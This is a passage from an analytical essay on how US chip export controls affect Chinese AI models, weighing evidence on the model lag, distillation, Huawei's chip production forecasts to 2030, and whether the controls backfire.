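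The size of the lag provides a second check. At the newer rate of efficiency improvement, the formula predicts that the compute gap between the two countries would produce a lag of six to eight months, well above the recent measurements of three to four months. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by two-thirds, the predicted lag falls to 2 to 3.5 months, close to what Epoch AI and Raschka found for open-weight models. That would mean distillation hid much of the effect of the chip shortage. But the formula has several adjustable parameters, and a 60-fold yearly gain in efficiency with no distillation would fit about as well.

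Developers' statements are harder to weigh. A Chinese founder who complains about chips may want sympathy from Beijing or an excuse for a late model, and one who plays the problem down may want to reassure investors. Spending by Chinese companies is more convincing. Buyers accepted a tripling in the price of H200 servers within a year, and companies rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad. They would hardly have done this if extra chips were of little use to them. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how many months of delay the shortage caused.

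### The case that the controls barely slowed the best models

In July 2025, AI Frontiers concluded from benchmarks that chip restrictions had not seriously slowed Chinese models. Models from Alibaba and DeepSeek scored close to American ones, and the gap had not grown in nearly three years of restrictions.

A year later, Kimi K3 strengthened this case. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to "weeks", according to Shen's (2026) *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Raschka's figure of 95 days suggests that they were too optimistic, but K3 was also useful outside benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

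The trend is the best part of the argument. Raschka's estimate of the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, and AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability also fell. Over roughly the same period, the gap in owned chips grew from 5:1 to at least 7:1. If a chip shortage were the main constraint on Chinese developers, the lag should have grown too.

Defenders of the controls can reasonably reply that K3 did not depend on the chips China owned. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for K3's development. K3's developer could still legally rent advanced chips at the time, so the model is weak evidence of what the company could have done without them.

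The answer is a better defense of the theory that compute matters than of the policy. BIS left renting chips legal for 49 months, so the controls China faced between 2022 and late 2026 included that gap. Judged by the best Chinese models, those controls had at most a modest effect.

### The case that they did slow them

The lag alone cannot show that the controls failed, because nobody knows what it would have been without them. Chinese developers have built models three or four months behind the frontier with a fraction of the American compute. They might have caught up or taken the lead if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, even though several companies had strong engineering and others had a lot of money to spend.

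The gap also seems wider on some difficult tasks than on general benchmarks. K3 never reached the highest level of control over its target in 41 cases, and it completed the simulated corporate attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. Such a lead matters in long tasks, where one failure can spoil the rest of the work. However, The Decoder suggested distillation may explain K3's weakness. The American models on public sale have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a developer that trains on their answers would probably collect few examples of successful ones. If so, K3's results reflect the limits of distillation more than a lack of chips.

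The most direct evidence of a slowdown is a November 2026 Reuters report on delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, though much of the report is about what might happen.

| Company | What has reportedly happened | What unnamed sources expect |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | It missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters | Release could slip from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later |
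| Moonshot | Safeguards against distillation slowed its work, and it cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia | The interval between major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute |

Z.ai missed its November target partly because of safeguards against distillation, and only the further slip into 2027 would be due to the remote-access rule. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, a source said the company had still hoped to finish training by the end of the year, so it would have missed the November target regardless of its supply of rented chips that month. If GLM-5.5 comes out by the end of March, the rule will have delayed it by three months at most.

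One of Reuters' sources says that safeguards against distillation have already slowed Moonshot's work. Constantin reports that the company has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. The expected effect of losing chips is larger. 陳 dates Moonshot's last three major models to July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next one, Kimi K4, would normally arrive around January 2027. The sources think the loss of chips could delay it until the middle of 2027.

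That six-month delay applies only if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute. Moonshot is trying harder to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. European data centres also need a licence if they supply more than the threshold, so renting there may not replace what Moonshot has lost. But the cancelled deal in Indonesia shows that the rule has disrupted one source of chips, not that Moonshot has lost them all. Moonshot had $150 million to commit to the deal, so lack of money is a poor explanation for this particular shortage.

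Releases between major versions could hide part of the delay. K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3, and Moonshot could release another improved version before K4. If it does not, and no other Chinese developer surpasses K3.1 Pro before July 2027, the lag on Raschka's measure will reach about ten months.

### Training a model and serving its users

A shortage of chips may limit how many people can use a model before it limits how good the model is. According to AI Frontiers, this is more likely than an effect on model quality. After R1 came out in January 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that year that a shortage of advanced chips could slow adoption by making AI scarcer or more expensive.

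Larger models make the problem worse. At one byte per parameter, K3's parameters fill the memory of 35 H100s before the chips store any data about users' requests. One such group can serve many people at once, but a company needs many groups to serve a country.

Yet up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused, according to media reports cited by AI Frontiers. Many medium-sized data centres are too unreliable to serve models at scale, and state-owned companies have often run them badly. A developer can therefore be short of good, well-connected chips while weaker ones sit unused elsewhere. Part of the shortage of chips for serving models comes from poor management and would remain even if the United States lifted every restriction.

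Prices also fit poorly with a severe shortage of chips for serving models, since a company that had to turn customers away would normally charge more. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost roughly $85 with either of two Anthropic models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek may have made its model unusually cheap to run, or may accept losses to attract users, but its price would still be hard to explain if chips were that scarce.

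Chinese developers can also get around the shortage when serving users abroad by publishing their models' parameters, which lets anyone with enough chips offer the models to customers. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, an American company that runs open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI handled for software developers at the end of March. A shortage in China therefore does little to keep foreign users from Chinese models. It limits the developers' earnings more, because much of the income goes to the companies that own the chips.

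There is less evidence on serving than on model quality. DeepSeek's restrictions and Wang's warning date from early 2025, before Huawei had built most of its recent chips and before Chinese companies had rented so many chips abroad. A real effect on serving is plausible, but nobody has published the figures needed to measure it.

### Results to look for in 2027

The remote-access rule should first affect models between May and August 2027. Raschka's lag at release is a convenient measure for that period because its method is simple and it has a value for January 2025.

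If Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips and one of them still releases a model no more than four months behind the frontier by the end of August, that would support the view that the controls barely slow the best models and weaken the defence that rented chips explain K3. A lag of more than six months at release would support the opposite view, especially if K4 had not appeared by July. If Chinese developers keep their overseas compute through licences, small unlinked sites or operators that ignore the rule, either result would provide little evidence about how much chips matter.

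Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot could help separate the effects of chip access from those of distillation. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, while Moonshot relies on rented chips. Both have faced stronger safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The loss of rented chips is the likelier cause if Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.ai, and blocked distillation is likelier if both slip by about the same amount. The comparison would be less reliable if Moonshot could still distil models from Google and Meta but Z.ai could not.

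American developers of open-weight models, such as Amazon, can serve as a control group because they face no chip restrictions. If their lag behind the leading American companies grows as much as the Chinese developers' lag does, the leaders have probably just become faster.

The best test for serving is to compare companies that offer the same model. Moonshot and American cloud companies can both offer a Kimi model once its parameters are public. If Moonshot limits new customers, answers more slowly or charges more than the American companies, it is probably short of chips for serving. If it matches them on all three while its number of users grows quickly, the controls are having little effect on deployment either.

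## Estimating how long the gap will last

Any delay that appears in Chinese models in 2027 will last only until Chinese companies can replace the chips the controls kept them from buying. A cumulative constraint ends when a country's own factories supply as much computing power each year as its companies would have bought without the control. Its models may trail for some years after that, because it still has to make up the earlier shortfall.

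### Finding the scarcest input

A chip industry's output is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the computing power of each. Whichever input runs out first limits the number of chips, so a forecaster has to project every input. Suppose a company has enough logic dies for a million chips, enough packaging capacity for 800,000 and enough high-bandwidth memory for 300,000. It can make 300,000 chips, or 150,000 H100-equivalents if each has half the speed of an H100. If its memory supply tripled, it could still make only 800,000 chips, because packaging would then run out first.

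In November 2026 memory still seemed to be the scarcest input for AI chips in China. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping some under its own name without saying who had made it. Stan (2026) cited in *HBM smuggling* a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers to find their own memory for its chips.

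### Huawei's output to 2030

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

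The estimate adds up the chips that could be made with memory from each source. In the table, an Ascend 950 counts as half an H100 and a 910C as about three quarters of one, so the last column is approximate.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
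| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Huawei's output would be about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2028, when Huawei would make roughly 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

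The 1 percent figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory. Including the 950PR raises Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans that later chips will use slower memory. But AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei intends to launch a 960PR in the third quarter of 2027. If that chip follows the 950PR's design, 1 percent will be too low.

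The forecast depends mainly on how fast CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the silicon wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of this memory in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Huawei also gets all the memory made by XMC, which produces a tenth as much as CXMT. A chip is finished five months after work on its memory wafers begins, so much of the capacity CXMT adds in late 2028 would not increase chip output until 2029. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia buys 52 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 44 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

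Huawei's share of Chinese memory makes little difference to the conclusion. If Huawei got all of CXMT's output in 2028, it would make about 1.5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia instead of 1 percent. The forecast also assumes that Huawei has enough logic dies and packaging to use the memory, and its output will be lower if it does not.

Epoch AI then separates Huawei's disadvantage into a shortage of memory and a weakness in what its chips do with that memory.

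| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The total is the product of the two rows above it. China's memory production grows quickly, but Nvidia gets more and more computing power out of each gigabyte, so the total gap only halves. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors in the same area as SMIC can, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to last through 2030. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which make a faulty chip more likely.

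Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should approach Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. The gap in computing power can still widen while the lag in years stays the same. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times as fast as Huawei's in 2026 and 17.5 times as fast in 2027.

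Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters most for serving models to users. Measured by bandwidth, its output of chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. China's shortage of chips for serving could therefore ease sooner than its shortage of chips for training.

Epoch AI made a rougher calculation for 2030, which optimistically assumed that China would use 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Under that assumption, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

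### An earlier forecast

The Council on Foreign Relations had reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 from public estimates of Huawei's chip production, without modeling memory supply. Its middle case put production at 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Even in its high case, which doubled all three numbers, Huawei's computing power fell from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

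Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. That matches the high case, which the Council had considered aggressive because it was twice the highest public estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between the Council's two cases. The Council therefore underestimated the number of chips, but was right that Huawei would produce only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The two forecasts are not fully independent, since both rely on the performance figures Huawei and Nvidia have published for future chips.

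Huawei has also moved faster than the Council expected. The Council thought Huawei would have no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Huawei now plans to release the first version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. An earlier launch does not give Huawei more memory, however. If the new chip is twice as fast but needs twice as much memory, Huawei can make only half as many, and the total computing power it produces stays the same.

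### When China could supply itself

Nvidia's total output is a high bar for comparison because Nvidia supplies the whole world, while Chinese companies would need only the share they would have bought without the controls. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026 is 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's output is about a fifth of that amount.

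By 2028 a fifth of Nvidia's output would be nearly 20 million. Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 comes close to this, but Nvidia's output will probably have grown by then. If it grew by half in 2029 and again in 2030, a fifth of it would be about 45 million, and Huawei's 12 to 18 million would cover a quarter to two fifths of the need. The constraint would then last into the 2030s even if China's memory industry grew very quickly.

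A less optimistic projection extends Epoch AI's central forecast, in which the gap on Chinese high-bandwidth memory halves between 2026 and 2028. If it kept halving every two years, it would fall from 100-fold in 2028 to 5-fold in about 2037. Output from other Chinese companies would bring the date forward by perhaps a year. A two-year trend is a weak basis for predicting the next decade, but the calculation shows how far China is from supplying itself.

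### What would overturn the forecasts

The most obvious possibility is a faster increase in memory production. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present its own high-bandwidth memory design in February 2027, with twice as many data connections as the current leading standard. But a conference paper doesn't show that anyone can make the memory cheaply or in large quantities. Twice as much Chinese memory in 2028 would still raise Huawei's output only from 1 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

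Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to close the gap. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, the memory would cost more than $40 billion and Huawei's output would still be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

In the longer term, Huawei hopes to avoid the limits of SMIC's process by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Without using EUV machines, it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. China can still import most of the tools for bonding the dies, and Chinese companies have long experience in packaging. Huawei has begun with phone chips and plans to use the technique in its AI chips from 2030.

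Phone chips are an easier start because small dies have fewer defects. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with about 1 percent of the large ones. The Ascend 950's dies are roughly 400 square millimetres, and by the same reasoning about one stack in eight would work. Huawei could improve on this by testing dies before stacking them, but it would still discard many. If it solved the problem well before 2030, both forecasts would underestimate its chips.

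A Chinese EUV machine, a large new source of foreign dies, looser equipment controls or a setback for Nvidia could also change the outlook. For example, a war in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, could drastically cut Nvidia's output while SMIC's factories kept running.

### Whether the controls backfire

Many critics of the chip controls think they will make China self-sufficient in chips sooner. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that when American companies cannot sell in China, Chinese chipmakers gain customers and a stronger reason to replace American products. American companies also lose revenue that would have paid for research on their next chips, and ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support companies with such high development costs. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion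 loss from the restriction on its H20 chip in April 2025.

Nvidia's leaders have argued along the same lines. Epoch AI reported in July 2025 that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had lobbied President Trump to allow H20 sales. Huang warned of lost revenue and said that the United States needed continued exports to keep its lead in AI. He also said that China was "right behind us". In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery suggests that Nvidia also fears the controls will force Chinese developers to build an alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which most AI developers depend.

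Chatham House argues against relying on the controls for a different reason. It expects smuggling and more efficient methods to get around any single restriction, and would add limits on large training runs and on cloud access to models. The more the controls leak, the more this argument applies and the less ITIF's does, because ITIF assumes that they keep American chips out well enough to leave the market to Chinese companies.

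The Chinese market has developed much as ITIF predicted. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and its competitor Cambricon are gaining sales as Nvidia retreats. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90% of the market. Huawei is also looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

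A larger market share for Chinese chipmakers does not mean that China has more computing power. If China stopped importing chips tomorrow, their share would rise to 100 percent without Chinese factories making any more chips. Beijing is also protecting the market by refusing to admit most H200s, so lifting the American controls would not necessarily reopen it.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and ITIF's own figures support them. The Chinese government created a semiconductor fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of 204 billion in 2019, and its 2017 AI plan identified hardware as a weakness. Early American restrictions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei may have partly prompted the 2019 fund, but not the 2014 one. The next fund, in 2024, was 344 billion yuan, 69 percent larger than the one before. The controls may therefore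 have increased an effort that was already under way.

The second reply is that Chinese chipmakers are short of equipment and memory, not customers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Huawei could not make enough 910Cs to meet existing demand. More orders would not let it make more chips that year, and it could not buy an EUV machine even with higher profits. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics centre ICLE, quotes Gregory Allen as saying that SMIC had planned to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month but that the equipment controls kept it far below that. Together, the American controls have probably reduced China's output of AI chips so far. ITIF and Thompson accept much of this reasoning, and both would keep strict controls on equipment while allowing sales of chips.

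Software is the strongest part of the backfire argument, because nobody needs restricted equipment to write it. Developers complain that CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, is unstable. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But Chinese developers who have no choice except Huawei will find CANN's faults and help fix them, and Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei's chips more useful than their specifications suggest. If CANN matures, some customers may stay with Huawei even after they can buy Nvidia's chips again.

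The argument about lost research money is weaker while demand for AI chips exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell most of the chips it cannot sell in China to other buyers. ICLE cites a finding by SemiAnalysis that American chip equipment makers also replaced lost Chinese sales within a few quarters and had some of their best years under the controls. If demand for AI chips fell, losing Chinese sales would matter much more.

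### A break-even example

The two sides disagree about whether the extra chips China makes because of export controls will ever exceed the chips the controls withhold. Suppose a control withholds 1 million H100-equivalents a year but also leads Chinese companies to make 50,000 more in the first year than they otherwise would have, and this extra output doubles every year.

| Year | Withheld that year (thousands) | Extra domestic output that year (thousands) | Running total, gain or loss (thousands) |
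|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | −950 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | −1,850 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | −2,650 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 400 | −3,250 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | −3,450 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,600 | −2,850 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 3,200 | −650 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 6,400 | +4,750 |

In year six, the extra output exceeds that year's loss for the first time. From year eight on, China has received more computing power in total than it would have without the control. If chips last only five years, those withheld in the first two years would have worn out by year seven, and China would have the larger working stock a year earlier.

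The result depends on the growth rates. If the withheld amount also doubles every year, the extra output stays at a twentieth of that amount, so it never catches up.

| Amount withheld | Extra domestic output | Extra output exceeds the year's loss | Running total turns positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Doubles yearly | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Constant | Grows by half yearly | Year 9 | Year 12 |
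| Doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Year 9 | Year 10 |
| Doubles yearly | Doubles yearly | Never | Never |

A constant amount is unrealistic, since Chinese companies would have bought more each year as chips improved. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to slightly more than double each year from 2026 to 2028, and China's purchases might have grown at a similar rate. In the same forecast, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory nearly triples each year. These growth rates resemble those in the third row, but that row applies only if Huawei can keep up the pace for nine years and the controls cause all of its growth. Beijing would have supported much of that growth without the controls, so break-even would probably come later, if at all.

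The example covers only chip controls. Equipment controls reduce the extra output, because Chinese companies that want to make more chips cannot buy the tools. If many tools got through anyway, domestic output could grow much faster and the chip controls would be more likely to backfire.

### Short and long horizons

A break-even date in year eight is a less serious objection if the most important advances in AI happen before then. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Those systems could help build even better ones, which might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

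On this view, a lag of months is worth having even if the controls eventually strengthen China's chip industry. Someone who expects the decisive advances in year three of the example can accept the surplus in year eight, because it would come too late to matter. A government that shares this expectation should favour controls that take effect quickly, such as those on finished chips and remote access, over new controls on chipmaking equipment.

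Amodei's number has not worked well as a threshold. By the end of 2025 China owned about 2 million H100-equivalents and rented another million abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 comes to more than $16 billion, at about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, though Amodei thought even $10 billion would be hard to hide. His argument about relative advantage still holds, because American companies have far more chips than he described and China's are divided among many developers. In January 2026 he still opposed selling H200s to China, comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Both he and Nvidia's leaders have commercial interests in the matter, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells chips.

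Thompson, writing in Stratechery in January 2025, accepted that the controls might help in the short term but thought that in the long run they would create competitors in an industry the United States dominates. ICLE attributes the disagreement to timing, arguing that if the most important advances take ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chips by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. A temporary lag would then not be worth it, because it would end before it mattered and leave behind a stronger competitor.

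That conclusion holds only if China catches up within the period. A long horizon doesn't favour a country that makes its own chips if the supply withheld from it grows as fast as its own extra output. Thompson was also less certain than his proposal to end the chip ban suggests. He later wrote in Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs* that ending it "might be a mistake", though tightening it could be wrong too.

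*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argued that chip policy would come too late if AI advances come soon, and doubted that it would matter if they come late. In the late case, it argued, the country that benefits more from AI will win, whoever makes the chips. That argument is incomplete, because a country needs chips to run AI throughout its economy.

Thompson raised another objection, which is strongest if Amodei is right about timing. China's dependence on TSMC gives it a reason not to attack Taiwan, and cutting China off weakens that reason. If Chinese leaders also expected AI to give the United States a decisive military advantage within a few years, they might decide to act before then. American AI companies depend on TSMC for nearly all their chips, so a war could deprive them of far more computing power than the controls withhold from China. A supporter of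 the controls who expects rapid progress therefore has to weigh a lag of several months against even a small increase in the risk of war.
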